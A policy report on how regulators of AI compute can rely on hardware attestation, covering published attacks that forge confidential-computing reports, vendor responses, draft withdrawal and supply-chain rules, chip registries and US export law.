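In September and October 2025, university researchers published three attacks, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, that require physical access to a server. The first two worked on servers with an older type of memory. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the third worked on newer machines with fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, puts the cost of the equipment at about $1,000. The researchers forged a TDX report with nonsensical measurements, and it passed verification at Intel's highest level of trust. According to SecurityWeek, the same work also broke NVIDIA's accelerator attestation because it relies on a confidential virtual machine on the host.

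In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated a fourth physical attack. It interfered with protected virtual machines on both Intel and AMD servers and forged attestation reports on TDX. The attack device is cheap and takes minutes to install.

Two other attacks reported in 2026 needed only software, which is worse for a regulator because an inspector would have no device to find. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the secret from which AMD's third-generation EPYC server processors, codenamed Milan, derive their signing keys. *Mior* (2026) describes a separate flaw in SEV-SNP that could let a malicious hypervisor forge valid attestation reports.

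| Finding | Products | Physical access needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, September 2025 | Intel SGX (an older protected environment) on third-generation Xeon | Yes | Forged reports |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon, AMD SEV-SNP | Yes | Undetected changes to protected virtual machines |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX on newer Xeons, AMD SEV-SNP | Yes | Forged TDX reports, broken accelerator attestation |
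| BadFuse, May 2026 | AMD EPYC Milan | No | Forged reports for any firmware version |
| Mior, September 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | No | Forged reports |
| DDRop, September 2026 | Intel TDX and SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Yes | Forged TDX reports |

Attestation has lost the most value for single, high-stakes claims, such as the result of an evaluation that decides whether a developer may release a model. A provider can fake the score in the running example with one compromised server, but it needs 10,000 different device identities to fake the existence or state of 10,000 servers, which is far harder to arrange.

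### The vendors' replies

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) responds to TEE.fail by stating that physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP and that the company plans no mitigation. Intel (2025) took the same position on WireTap and Battering RAM and declined to issue a CVE, the identifier the industry uses to track a vulnerability. It said that its memory encryption gives limited secrecy against someone with physical access and does not stop that person from altering data or replaying old data. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Arm also placed Battering RAM out of scope, and *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* lists NVIDIA among the companies that exclude physical attacks.

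The vendors can fairly answer that they published these limits years earlier. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objects that physical access is exactly what a secure enclave should withstand. The vendors' position is stronger for a bank renting machines from a large cloud company, because a thief would have to get past real guards and cameras, but Schneier's objection is decisive for a regulator.

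In the absence of a patch for the WireTap attack, Intel recommends running servers in secure premises and choosing cloud providers with independent physical security, according to The Hacker News (2025). When the provider itself is under suspicion, following this advice means trusting it to protect the servers from physical attack. The attestation report does not help either, because it contains no evidence that anyone is preventing physical attacks at the machine's location (*Proof of Cloud*, 2025).

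Intel has proposed a partial remedy called Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which an operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. The Ritual engineer calls it the most important near-term development, although the tools had not shipped at the time of the post. The endorsement would identify the company responsible for a machine to a regulator, but it would not rule out tampering by that company.

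Vendors also exclude many side channels, which leak information through effects such as timing. AMD's *SNPeek* describes the techniques in one such paper as known and out of scope, and Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) leaves the defence to the software inside the protected machine. Such a leak does not directly falsify a score, but a provider that trains its own models could use it to learn the evaluation's questions and prepare its next model for them. The evaluation's author should therefore follow Intel's guidance and change the questions often.

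A vendor can choose to fix an out-of-scope flaw. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* covers a flaw that requires physical access, and the company still released updates for it in December 2025. A regulator could make such fixes a condition of recognition, though a small country would have little leverage over a company the size of AMD.

### Repair by update

Repair usually starts when a researcher reports a flaw privately and agrees not to disclose it until a set date. Shen and Qin reported their first finding to AMD on 6 January 2026. AMD set publication for 24 February, then asked for a delay until 12 May because the flaw also affected a line of workstation processors. The public, including regulators, therefore learned of the flaw 126 days after it was reported.

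The vendor next releases new firmware or new microcode, the low-level instructions that control how a processor works. In one case, AMD fixed a flaw that could let an administrator load malicious microcode. Once a provider had installed the update and restarted a machine, the machine's attestation report showed that the fix was active. The vendor also publishes new reference values. AMD (2026) listed flaws in its processors in a May bulletin, with the firmware that fixes each one, the release date and, where relevant, the minimum version that a verifier should demand. One fix dates from September 2024, so some providers may already have been running it for twenty months.

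A verifier must be able to trust the version number in the report, because unpatched firmware could lie about itself. AMD's solution is to make the signing key depend on the version. Each chip holds a secret root value, *s*₂₅₅, and computes a chain of further values from it,

*s*ᵢ₋₁ = H(*s*ᵢ),

where H is a hash function. In simplified form, firmware with security version *v* receives only *s*ᵥ and derives its signing key from that. Nobody can run a hash function backwards, so version 7 can compute the values for version 6 and below, but not for version 8. A signature made with the version 8 key therefore proves that the firmware is at least that new, provided the root value stays secret.

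The last part of the repair is revoking certificates. If somebody has copied the key of a known machine, the manufacturer can revoke that machine's certificate, and every verifier that checks for revocations will reject its reports. Revocation works badly when any machine of a type might be compromised and nobody knows which ones are, because the manufacturer would have to revoke the certificates of all of them, including machines with honest owners.

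### When no update is enough

Shen and Qin showed that an attacker can obtain the root value from which AMD's version keys are derived. With it, the attacker can compute the key for every firmware version, including versions that AMD has not yet written. Part of the flaw is in start-up code built into the chip at the factory, so no update can remove it. AMD's response, *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader*, states that firmware released since 2021 blocks the first step of the attack. The company told the researchers that it saw no need for further action on the second step, because it depends on the first. That is enough for a customer whose provider keeps its firmware current, but a provider that wants to cheat can run firmware that lacks the block.

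DDRop shows that the memory encryption in these processors keeps data secret but cannot confirm that the data is current. The Ritual engineer notes that microcode cannot change the encryption engine. Newer processors help only in part. Intel offers an integrity mode on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, which gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. TEE.fail and DDRop came later, and TEE.fail affected both of those generations.

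Some flaws could be fixed, but the vendor has stopped fixing the product. In August 2024, AMD (2024) marked two flaws in an older EPYC generation "No fix planned". A regulator should treat a chip with such a flaw as it would one with a flaw in silicon.

Buying several generations from one vendor also does little to spread the risk. A flaw that AMD disclosed in October 2025 affected Milan and the two generations after it, according to *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-3020*, a notice from the server supplier Thomas-Krenn. That flaw had a firmware fix.

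### Tamper evidence and tamper resistance

If software cannot fix a vulnerability to physical attack, a regulator can try to stop people from reaching the hardware, or make sure it finds out when they do. A tamper-proof device would protect the secrets stored on it whatever its owner did to it. A tamper-evident device may be breached, but the attack leaves marks that an inspector can find and the owner cannot easily hide.

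*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes the first kind. Each accelerator would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that signs claims about the accelerator's work. If anyone tampered with the enclosure, the device would wipe its keys and could also disable the accelerator permanently. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a variant in which the device calculates its key from physical measurements of the enclosure, so damage changes the key. No accelerator on sale has either feature. In November, *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026) reported that AMD is adding tamper resistance to some of its silicon. These appear to be its Versal line of reconfigurable chips, not its server processors.

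Tamper evidence is closer to deployment. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) outlines a project to adapt seals, locks and cameras to existing data centres, and estimates that it would take two to ten person-years of work, with deployment in one to three years.

Ansari argues from the cost of attacks that tamper evidence is enough. A company will comply if cheating costs more than complying, so its hardware only has to be expensive to defeat. A state's laboratory can defeat almost any chip, but it cannot plausibly open and alter thousands of them one at a time, and a few altered chips will leave traces. The argument is convincing for claims about a whole fleet but weaker for the safety evaluation, where one altered server is enough to falsify the result and discovery may come after the developer has released the model. The regulator can reduce this risk by inspecting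 the seals before it accepts the score.

An intact seal also covers the whole period since someone applied it, while an inspector who finds nothing inside an unsealed server learns about that day only. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* cautions that inspections can only be so thorough and favors hardware that prevents tampering. Repairs are the obvious weak point because they give a provider a legitimate reason to break a seal. Meta's Llama 3 training run had about four chip and memory faults a day. Many of those faults would not have required anyone to open a rack, but a provider could claim that they did.

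### A rule for withdrawal

The following invented clause uses the four levels from the earlier invented scale. On that scale, a Level 2 provider may alter software but does not tamper with hardware, and a Level 3 provider opens machines.

> (1) A manufacturer of recognised hardware must notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of any flaw that could let someone, including the machine's owner, produce a false report. It must do so even if it considers the flaw outside its threat model. (2) Within 14 days, the regulator must decide at which levels the flaw defeats the evidence. (3) If an update removes the flaw and a report can prove that the update is present, providers have 30 days to install it. (4) The regulator may suspend recognition immediately, for up to 90 days, if the flaw allows forgery without physical access or if there are signs that someone is exploiting it. (5) If no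 update removes the flaw, recognition at the affected levels continues only for machines under the safeguards in Schedule 4, and only until a date the regulator publishes. (6) Past reports remain valid, but the regulator must order a new evaluation of any model still in service whose release depended on an affected report. (7) A provider is not liable for a past report merely because the hardware later lost recognition.

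Under paragraph 1, a regulator would have learned of Shen and Qin's first finding by 9 January, four months before the public did. Vendors will worry about leaks and about governments that might use the flaw themselves, so the notice can leave out how the attack works and give only the products, the effect on attestation and the expected date of a fix.

The severity test in paragraph 2 should not rely on the industry's own ratings. AMD's microcode flaw scored 7.2 out of 10 on the common severity scale, which lowers a score when the attacker needs administrator privileges, even though a provider always has those privileges on its own machines. Intel issued no CVE for WireTap, so a rule triggered by a CVE would never have applied to it. Under the clause, TEE.fail and DDRop would end Level 3 recognition for the affected processors, but not Level 2. BadFuse and *Mior* would end Level 2 recognition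 as well, since they need only software.

Gloria Z would treat older firmware as insecure as soon as a patch exists. The verifier should do so, marking reports from unpatched machines on the first day, because the patch may help attackers find the flaw. Penalties can come later, because updates require restarts and the server's maker often has to adapt the vendor's firmware first. The 30 days should start when the server maker releases its version. The Trusted Computing Group notes that large AI clusters have almost no spare machines, so if many fail attestation at once, the whole cluster stands idle.

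The safeguards in Schedule 4 could include sealed racks, cameras and unannounced inspections. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) also calls for shielded racks and for entrance vestibules that stop one person from following another through a door. These measures protect AI models against intruders. They would guard against tampering by the provider only if the regulator or its laboratory applied the seals and held the camera footage.

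Paragraph 6 is a compromise. Rechecking an old report's signature will not reveal a forgery made with a genuine key, so the only real remedy is to repeat the evaluation on sound hardware. Repeating every evaluation would overwhelm the laboratories, and many of them cover models that nobody uses any more.

### A flaw in most of the fleet

In a hypothetical country, providers run 10,000 recognised servers with eight accelerators each. The law bars AI work on any accelerator that cannot supply recognised evidence at Level 3. Researchers then announce that anyone with physical access to the processors in 8,000 of the servers, which host 64,000 accelerators, can forge attestation reports. No update will fix the flaw, and new processors are 18 months away.

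The regulator could keep accepting the reports. This costs nothing at first, but every provider, and every foreign government that relies on the country's evaluations, now knows that a false score is possible. Or the regulator could enforce the law as written and switch off the 64,000 accelerators. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour each, that would cost $4.6 million a day, or about $2.5 billion over 18 months, and it would stop hospitals and banks from using services unrelated to the evaluation.

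Sealing makes a third course possible. The affected servers fill 2,000 racks. Five inspection teams, each sealing ten racks a day, would need 40 working days, or eight weeks. If every rack stayed off until it was sealed, the average wait would be four weeks and the total cost about $129 million. If the racks kept running, the regulator would accept weaker evidence for up to eight weeks.

It would do better to divide the work by importance. On the first day the teams seal 50 racks, which hold 1,600 accelerators, and only those racks and the 2,000 unaffected servers may run evaluations that decide a release. All other machines keep running, and the regulator treats reports from those machines as Level 2 evidence until the teams get to them. At the Llama 3 fault rate, the 50 racks would have a fault every two or three days, so an inspector could attend each repair. The full 2,000 racks would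 have about 16 faults a day, too many for five teams that are still sealing racks.

Inspectors also have to deal with keys that a provider copied before they arrived, because a seal does not stop someone from using a copied key elsewhere. A factory reset gives an Intel machine a new platform identity, and under Intel's proposed endorsement scheme, any statement signed for the old identity lapses. If an inspector watches the reset and the operator then signs a statement for the new identity, reports forged under the old one will fail. A reset would not help with Milan processors, because their root value is permanent, so the regulator would have to withdraw recognition from them altogether.

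The law caused much of the trouble by making all AI work depend on Level 3 evidence. If it had required that level only for release decisions, the regulator would not have had to consider a shutdown.

The example is optimistic in assuming 2,000 unaffected servers. NVIDIA names only Intel and AMD processors as hosts for confidential computing on Hopper and Blackwell, and TEE.fail and DDRop each affect both companies' products. A state that adopted Level 3 today for those accelerators would have no unaffected servers to fall back on, so it should require sealed racks from the start.

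## Which supply chain practices to require

Seals on a rack protect the accelerators inside only after an inspector applies them. By then several companies have handled each chip, and any of them could have copied its key, loaded altered firmware or substituted another part. Supply chain rules cover this earlier period, as well as later occasions when someone has a good reason to break a seal. A compute provider can log its own repairs, but it can't observe the foundry that made the chip. If a law requires the provider to supply foundry records, the provider will probably pass on whatever assurance the seller chooses to give.

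### From design to disposal

| Stage | Main risk | Practice | Evidence | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | A flaw or hidden function in the circuits or start-up code | Independent review | Signed report naming the version | Chip company |
| Fabrication | Altered circuits, or extra chips that nobody counts | Reconciling wafers, good chips and scrap | Production records | Foundry |
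| Packaging and testing | Somebody copies a key or certifies a false one | Keys generated on the chip, audited certification | Device certificate, audit report | Packager or chip company |
| Server assembly | Swapped parts, altered firmware | Signed component inventory, signed firmware | Inventory, reference values | Server maker |
| Shipping | Theft, diversion, tampering | Vetted carriers, numbered seals, checks on arrival | Custody record | Seller and carrier, then the provider |
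| Installation | The machine is not the one the provider ordered | Attestation of every device | Attestation result, registry entry | Provider |
| Repair | Somebody fits an attack device under cover of a fault | Registered spares, two people present, new seals | Repair log, new attestation | Provider and repairer |
| Disposal | Sale to an unknown buyer, or a key recovered from scrap | Witnessed destruction or registered sale | Destruction certificate, registry entry | Provider and recycler |

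The provider can produce most of the evidence for the last three stages itself. For shipping, it can prove what arrived but not what happened on the way. Evidence for earlier stages has to come from suppliers, so the law should require the manufacturer to provide it directly as a condition of recognising the hardware.

Some of these risks are better documented than others. Diversion is common enough to have produced criminal cases. Tampering in transit has also happened. A 2010 US National Security Agency document, which journalists published in 2014, describes staff intercepting network equipment on its way to customers, installing implants and sending it on. Evidence of sabotage inside factories is much weaker. Bloomberg reported in 2018 that Chinese agents had hidden tiny chips on Super Micro's server boards, but the company and its customers Apple and Amazon denied it, and nobody has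 publicly produced such a board. A regulator with few staff should probably start with requirements for keys, firmware and custody, and add requirements for foundries later.

### Proving what a device is

A manufacturer identity certificate, which authenticates a chip's key, is only as trustworthy as the place where the manufacturer issues it, which may be a subcontractor's factory. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Erik Wood of the chipmaker Infineon said that in 2020 the company studied using isolated secure rooms at a subcontractor for final programming and testing, and found that they would raise the cost of a $2 microcontroller to $5. Infineon decided instead to put a key in each chip at the factory. The customer later gets a token online to take control of the chip, and checks its memory for anything that shouldn't be there.

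Infineon's choice made sense for a $2 part. An accelerator costs tens of thousands of dollars, so even a far more expensive secure room would add little to its price. A regulator could reasonably require both the factory key and an audit of the room.

A server also needs its own identity. In the Trusted Computing Group's platform certificate format, the server maker signs a list of the components in one particular machine. The list also ties each TPM to its server. When the machine arrives, the buyer's software compares the list with the components it detects. The reliability of this check depends on how each component identifies itself. An accelerator can prove its identity with a key, but a memory module usually just reports a serial number, which a counterfeiter can copy.

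The platform certificate is one kind of component inventory. An inventory helps identify the affected servers when a flaw appears, though it doesn't make them safer. In the earlier example of a flaw in most of the fleet, the regulator had to know on the first day which 8,000 of the 10,000 servers contained the bad processor. But vendors often treat the names of their suppliers as commercial secrets, and errors accumulate with each further tier of suppliers, so a workable rule might require entries only for parts that run firmware or hold a key.

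A chip that requires signed firmware accepts only firmware with the manufacturer's signature. This keeps outsiders from loading their own code as long as the signing key stays secret. In 2023, criminals leaked firmware signing keys stolen from the computer maker MSI, and anyone with the files could then sign malicious code for the affected products. A signature also doesn't show whether the manufacturer signed a special version for one customer or government. If the manufacturer has to publish a reference value for every release, the verifier can reject any version missing from the list, even one with a valid signature. The manufacturer should keep old values available, because a laboratory rechecking a five-year-old report will need them. The publication requirement should also cover firmware for the server's management controller, a small computer on the motherboard that staff use to restart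 and update the machine remotely.

A published value shows that everyone has the same firmware, but that firmware may still be bad. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data centre designs, runs a review scheme called S.A.F.E. An approved security company examines a vendor's firmware and signs a short report containing the hash of the version it examined. A verifier could accept only hashes that appear in such reports. However, the vendor pays for the review, and reviewers working to a deadline will miss things. A full review of every patch would also delay the most important fixes, so a rule should let a security patch run provisionally while the reviewer checks the changes.

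### Custody and repair

A chain-of-custody record lists everyone who held the hardware, with the date of each handover and signatures from both sides. The signatures don't prove that the crate held the right machine. The server maker can partly address this by recording an attestation report from each server before sealing the crate. The provider then repeats the attestation on arrival and compares the device keys, which would immediately reveal a swapped accelerator unless it carried a copy of the original's key.

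Network checks on a chip's location give limited visibility during shipping and warehousing (Avellar, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*), because the chip has no power. The older method, in which employees follow the goods from the factory to the customer, is expensive and open to abuse, according to Semiconductor Engineering. Numbered seals and a prompt check on arrival cost far less, and the regulator can reserve escorts for hardware meant for the most important evaluations.

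Repairs are harder to control than deliveries because there are so many. If a provider with 10,000 accelerators had chip and memory faults at the same rate as Meta's Llama 3 run, and every fault required a new accelerator, it would replace about 900 a year. No inspector could attend them all. The provider could instead keep a stock of spares that it has already registered and attested. When an accelerator fails, two employees open the server, fit a registered spare, reseal the rack and run attestation again, and the log records the device keys of the old and new accelerators. The regulator can then compare the log with the manufacturer's record of returned parts. It should also inspect any server that staff open far more often than its neighbours.

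The 900 failed chips still contain their keys. Maarten Bron of the test equipment company Keysight told Semiconductor Engineering that someone who extracted the identifiers from a decommissioned chip could in theory use them to impersonate a processor or accelerator. Wiping the customer's data does not remove this risk. The provider should have each failed chip's certificate revoked, and either return the chip to the manufacturer or destroy it in front of a witness.

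### Chip registries

A chip registry records who owns each accelerator and where it is. The manufacturer can supply the first entries, because it has already certified a key for every recent chip. After that the registry works like a set of accounts. If a provider starts the year with *B* accelerators, receives *R*, sells *S*, returns *M* to the manufacturer and destroys *D*, it should end the year with

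*E* = *B* + *R* − *S* − *M* − *D*.

Suppose a provider starts with 10,000 accelerators, receives 3,000, sells 500, returns 900 and destroys 100. It should then have 11,500. If the verifier has valid reports from 11,380 different device keys, 120 accelerators are unaccounted for. They may be spares on a shelf, in which case an inspector can ask staff to plug them in.

Every entry except destruction involves a second party, so the 500 sales should match 500 purchases in the buyers' accounts. A provider can hide a sale only if the buyer helps and keeps the chips out of every data centre that reports. Destruction needs a witness because no second party records it. Chips that leave the country are the largest gap, unless the receiving country also keeps a registry and shares it.

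No state appears to run such a registry. Ansari lists registries among the proposals for international agreements and points out that export controls rest on the assumption that somebody can detect diversion after a sale, but provide no means of doing so. US export law requires a simpler count under a licence exception for advanced chip manufacturing, which BIS (the Bureau of Industry and Security) created in January 2025. Companies that use the exception to send controlled chips abroad for development, production or storage must track how many items enter and leave each facility, and update the records at least every six months. The count covers factories and warehouses but not the data centres that eventually use the chips. The exception survived the rule changes of November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster.

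### Rules about how suppliers work

The practices described so far govern conduct, and any supplier can in principle follow them. Other rules exclude suppliers because of who they are. These exclusions address the risk that a manufacturer itself wants to cheat, in which case even a perfect custody record doesn't help. They don't prevent theft at an airport or careless handling of keys by a permitted supplier.

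NIST SP 800-161 is the most detailed American text on suppliers' conduct. NIST revised it in 2022 and made smaller updates in 2024. It covers provenance, tamper protection, inspection, authenticity and disposal. Under one control, an organisation should track the configuration of parts awaiting repair or return to service, a period that a dishonest provider could exploit. The text repeatedly states that organisations should require their main contractors to pass requirements on to relevant subcontractors. However, it is guidance, so it binds a private company only through a contract or another rule. NIST leaves the provenance control out of even its strictest standard baseline for federal systems, so an agency that wants it has to add it.

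An implementing regulation under NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, has set binding rules for cloud and data centre companies since late 2024. They must have a supply chain security policy, choose suppliers partly by their security practices, and keep a directory of suppliers and the products each one provides. Where appropriate, contracts must include a right to audit the supplier or receive audit reports. For purchases that matter to security, companies must set requirements covering updates over the product's lifetime and information about its hardware and software components. A company that considers a "where appropriate" requirement inappropriate must document why.

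National authorities enforce the regulation under laws that many member states passed late. NIS2's recitals also exclude data centres that a company runs for its own purposes, so an AI developer that owns its machines and rents none of them out could fall outside the data centre rules. A compute law that simply referred to NIS2 would then miss providers that report on their own models, which have the strongest reason to cheat.

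In 2026 the European standards body ETSI published TS 104 033, a specification for AI computing platforms. According to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*, a platform must support secure start-up, forbid remote access to the most powerful administrator accounts, isolate customers who share an accelerator and protect its logs from alteration. The specification also covers a "Model Bill of Materials", a verifiable record of how a developer built and trained a model. This record would help the regulator in the running example, who wants to know which model took the test, but it does not list hardware. The requirements described in the article all concern a platform in operation, and none covers where the accelerators came from or who handled them. The specification is voluntary unless a law or contract adopts it.

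### Rules about who the supplier is

American procurement law excludes some suppliers by name. Section 889 of the 2019 defence authorisation act bars federal agencies from buying certain telecommunications and video equipment from Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua. Since August 2020 it has also barred agencies from contracting with companies that use such equipment as a substantial part of any system, even if that system is unrelated to the government contract. The ban therefore applies across a cloud company's whole network. But under the procurement rules, contractors need only make a "reasonable inquiry" into information they already have, which need not include an audit.

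A similar ban on semiconductors, Section 5949 of the 2023 defence authorisation act, takes effect on 23 December 2027. It covers products with chips from three Chinese companies, SMIC, YMTC and CXMT. YMTC makes storage chips and CXMT makes memory chips, so the ban could affect ordinary server parts made several tiers below the company that sold the server. Contractors may rely on their suppliers' certificates of compliance, which is cheap and probably the only way to cover millions of parts. But if a supplier near the bottom of the chain issues a false certificate, every company above it can pass the error on.

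In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act, which has not yet been adopted. The current act mainly governs certification. The revision would also let the Commission designate countries that pose serious cybersecurity concerns, identify suppliers controlled by those countries as high-risk, and ban those suppliers' components from key assets in the sectors NIS2 covers, including cloud and data centres. Mobile networks would face the strictest requirement, with up to 36 months to remove such components.

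Regulators can check a supplier's name more easily than its practices. A clerk can compare an invoice with a list of excluded companies in minutes, while a laboratory needs months to test whether an operator can extract a chip's key. However, companies can change names or hide behind intermediaries. Avellar recommends software that searches corporate filings for concealed ownership, but notes that it can only screen buyers before a sale, not monitor them afterwards. Exclusion is also less practical when there are few suppliers. Three companies make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory in leading accelerators, and TSMC fabricates the data centre accelerators of both NVIDIA and AMD, so a state that excluded TSMC would have almost no accelerators left to buy.

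It seems best to exclude a supplier only when no practice could address the concern, such as when a hostile government can order it to hand over its keys. The regulator should publish its reasons, as with a register of recognised hardware, and allow time to replace the supplier's products. For other suppliers, rules on conduct work better because a supplier that fails to meet them can improve.

### What US chip export rules have asked of data centres

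US export law contained the closest thing to a complete set of supply chain rules for AI data centres, but those rules never took effect in practice.

BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) expanded a programme for trusted buyers so that approved data centres could receive advanced chips without a separate licence for each shipment. Approved operators needed further authorisation to pass the hardware to anyone else. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that the review could require detailed information about an operator's customers, security and compliance procedures, and that the host country had to assure the United States that the technology would be safe.

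BIS's January 2025 AI diffusion rule expanded the programme and added conditions, several of which closely match the stages in the table above.

| Subject | Condition in the diffusion rule |
|---|---|
| Shipping | A security plan with validated carriers, a "positive chain of custody", measures against theft and tampering, and an inventory on arrival |
| Incidents in transit | A report of any theft, loss or tampering within 30 days |
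| Tampering on site | Software and hardware mechanisms to detect and defeat it |
| Stock | An account of chips in each facility every six months, including those lost, damaged, moved or resold |
| Disposal | Verifiable procedures for wiping and disposing of chips |
| Suppliers | No dependence on advanced chips or certain network equipment from companies with headquarters in China or other listed countries |
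| Checks | Annual certification of baseline security by an accredited assessor, five years of records, and cooperation with audits |

The conditions combined rules on conduct with the exclusion of suppliers, and made the data centre operator responsible for custody, working with the chip's seller. That was sensible for the journey from the seller to the data centre, but the conditions covered earlier stages much less thoroughly. They didn't require a component inventory, an independent firmware review or published reference values, and "mechanisms to detect and defeat tampering" could mean almost anything from a sticker to a sealed enclosure. The rule was also designed for an operator that might lose chips to China, so an operator that wanted to falsify an evaluation could have met most of the conditions.

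BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026. The 2024 programme predates the rule, so its original terms presumably apply again. The custody and disposal conditions are therefore now useful mainly as wording that regulators can draw on when drafting new rules.

Until 2026, US export controls did not stop a data centre from renting out chips remotely to a customer that could not have bought them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, traces that position to a 2009 BIS opinion. BIS rescinded that position in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that restricts Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres. The rule also requires data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters to investigate their customers,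 including any direct or indirect ownership from the restricted countries.

Data centres need a licence once they provide such customers with more than 12 million TPP in total, from one site or several linked ones. That is about 760 H200s, or 333 B200s, enough to fill 42 servers. According to Morrison Foerster, a data centre that begins such a service after the original export also needs a licence, even if it was not a party to that export. In the five countries where most purchases now need a licence, BIS exempts companies with American headquarters or parents, provided certain reports are filed.

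Foundries and packagers already had duties under a January 2025 rule that aimed to give foundries "objective, bright-line rules" for spotting risky orders (Federal Register, 2025). The law presumes that certain advanced logic chips are controlled data centre chips, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff. A company can overcome this presumption in several ways, such as by having an approved packager confirm that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The packager sees the finished chip, so it can catch a designer that has falsely described the order. The November rule closes some of these routes for designers in countries that need a licence for AI chips.

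The US government learns a good deal from these duties about who designs, buys and rents advanced chips. A compute regulator could use the resulting records to start a registry, but not to decide whether to trust an attestation report, because the duties were not written to show whether anyone copied a key or opened a server. The records are also hard to check. Avellar reports that BIS has a small budget and outdated technology, and that no system yet exists for accrediting independent export auditors. A state that relied on custody records would need such auditors early, because its own staff could read only a small share of the records.

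### A draft rule and three difficult purchases

This invented clause, which uses the earlier scale of four levels, gives each duty to the company best able to carry it out.

> (1) A manufacturer of recognised accelerators must have an accredited auditor examine how it creates and certifies device keys, publish a reference value for every firmware release, obtain an independent review of the firmware that starts the chip and signs its reports, and give the regulator a list of the devices it sells. (2) A server maker must sign an inventory of every part that runs firmware or holds a key. (3) Each company that takes custody of an accelerator must record the date, the device's certificate and the previous holder. (4) A provider must attest every device and compare it with the inventory within 14 days of delivery, and must report any mismatch within 72 hours. (5) A provider must enter each repair,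 sale and disposal in the registry within seven days. (6) If an accelerator's custody record has a gap, its reports count only up to Level 2 until the device receives a new key under the regulator's supervision. (7) If a manufacturer does not meet paragraph 1, the regulator may recognise its hardware up to Level 2 for no more than two years, and must publish the reason.

Suppose a small provider buys 64 servers, with 512 accelerators, from a reseller. It has no contract with the chip company and can't demand evidence from it, but under paragraph 1 it doesn't need to, because the regulator has already collected the manufacturer's evidence once for all buyers. The provider has to run the checks in paragraph 4, which software can largely automate, and keep its own log. The main risk is that a reseller abroad ignores paragraph 3 and leaves a gap in the provider's records. The accelerators could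 then still run ordinary work and routine evaluations at Level 2, but not the evaluations that decide a release. To offer those, the provider would have to buy from a seller that accepts the custody duty in its contract, and would probably pay more. The rule favours large companies that buy directly, but the regulator could reduce that advantage by publishing a list of resellers that keep proper records.

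Second-hand accelerators are a more serious problem because the previous owner had the chips to itself for years and may have extracted a key before selling them. If the same device key signs reports from two cities within an hour, the verifier can tell that someone has copied it. But a careful cheater would use the copy only while the real chip was switched off, so the absence of such reports is weak evidence that the key wasn't copied.

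The proper remedy is a new key, but an accelerator whose only key was fused in at the factory cannot get one. Caliptra, the open root-of-trust design, partly solves this by letting the owner add random bits to the chip after purchase. The chip derives a new identity key from those bits and its factory secret, so someone who copied only the factory secret can no longer compute the key. An inspector would have to supply the bits and keep them hidden from the new owner, because a provider that knew both values could compute the key itself. Older chips without this feature would stay at Level 2, which would lower their resale value and might persuade large providers to keep better custody records from the start.

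In the last case, the only supplier of a suitable accelerator refuses to let anyone review its firmware. If the regulator denies recognition, providers in that state have no hardware they can use to comply. If it grants recognition anyway, paragraph 1 becomes optional for the company that matters most. Paragraph 7 is a compromise that lets ordinary work continue but rules out the most important evaluations, unless the regulator can get evidence for those another way, such as by having an inspector watch the test on a machine the regulator supplies.

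A company that refuses to publish its source code may still let a reviewer read it on company premises, under a confidentiality agreement, and release only a hash and a verdict. A small state has little leverage to obtain even that, but it could accept a review that a larger state has already obtained, or negotiate together with its neighbours. The EU can demand more because it can set conditions on selling in its market. From December 2027, its Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers of most digital products to keep an inventory of software components and give it to market surveillance authorities on request. The two-year limit in paragraph 7 would put some pressure on the supplier, but only if providers believed that the regulator would let recognition lapse. That may be hard for a regulator whose providers have no other hardware.

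## The US chip security bill and location verification

Congress has more leverage over accelerator vendors than most legislatures because NVIDIA and AMD are American companies. The Chip Security Act, before Congress since May 2025, would use some of that leverage against smuggling. It would require every exported AI chip to have a "chip security mechanism", a technical or physical means of detecting that someone has diverted the chip. The bill concerns where chips are rather than what they run, so it would not create a regime for regulating compute. But its drafters, like a compute regulator, had to decide whether to write the method into the law or leave it to a government department, and their choice has changed between versions.

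### Progress through Congress

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) on 8 May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed another version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes and criticises parts of the committee's version. In late June, Representative Bill Huizenga offered a third version as an amendment to the annual defence bill, separate from the amendment on export ceilings. The House passed its defence bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*).

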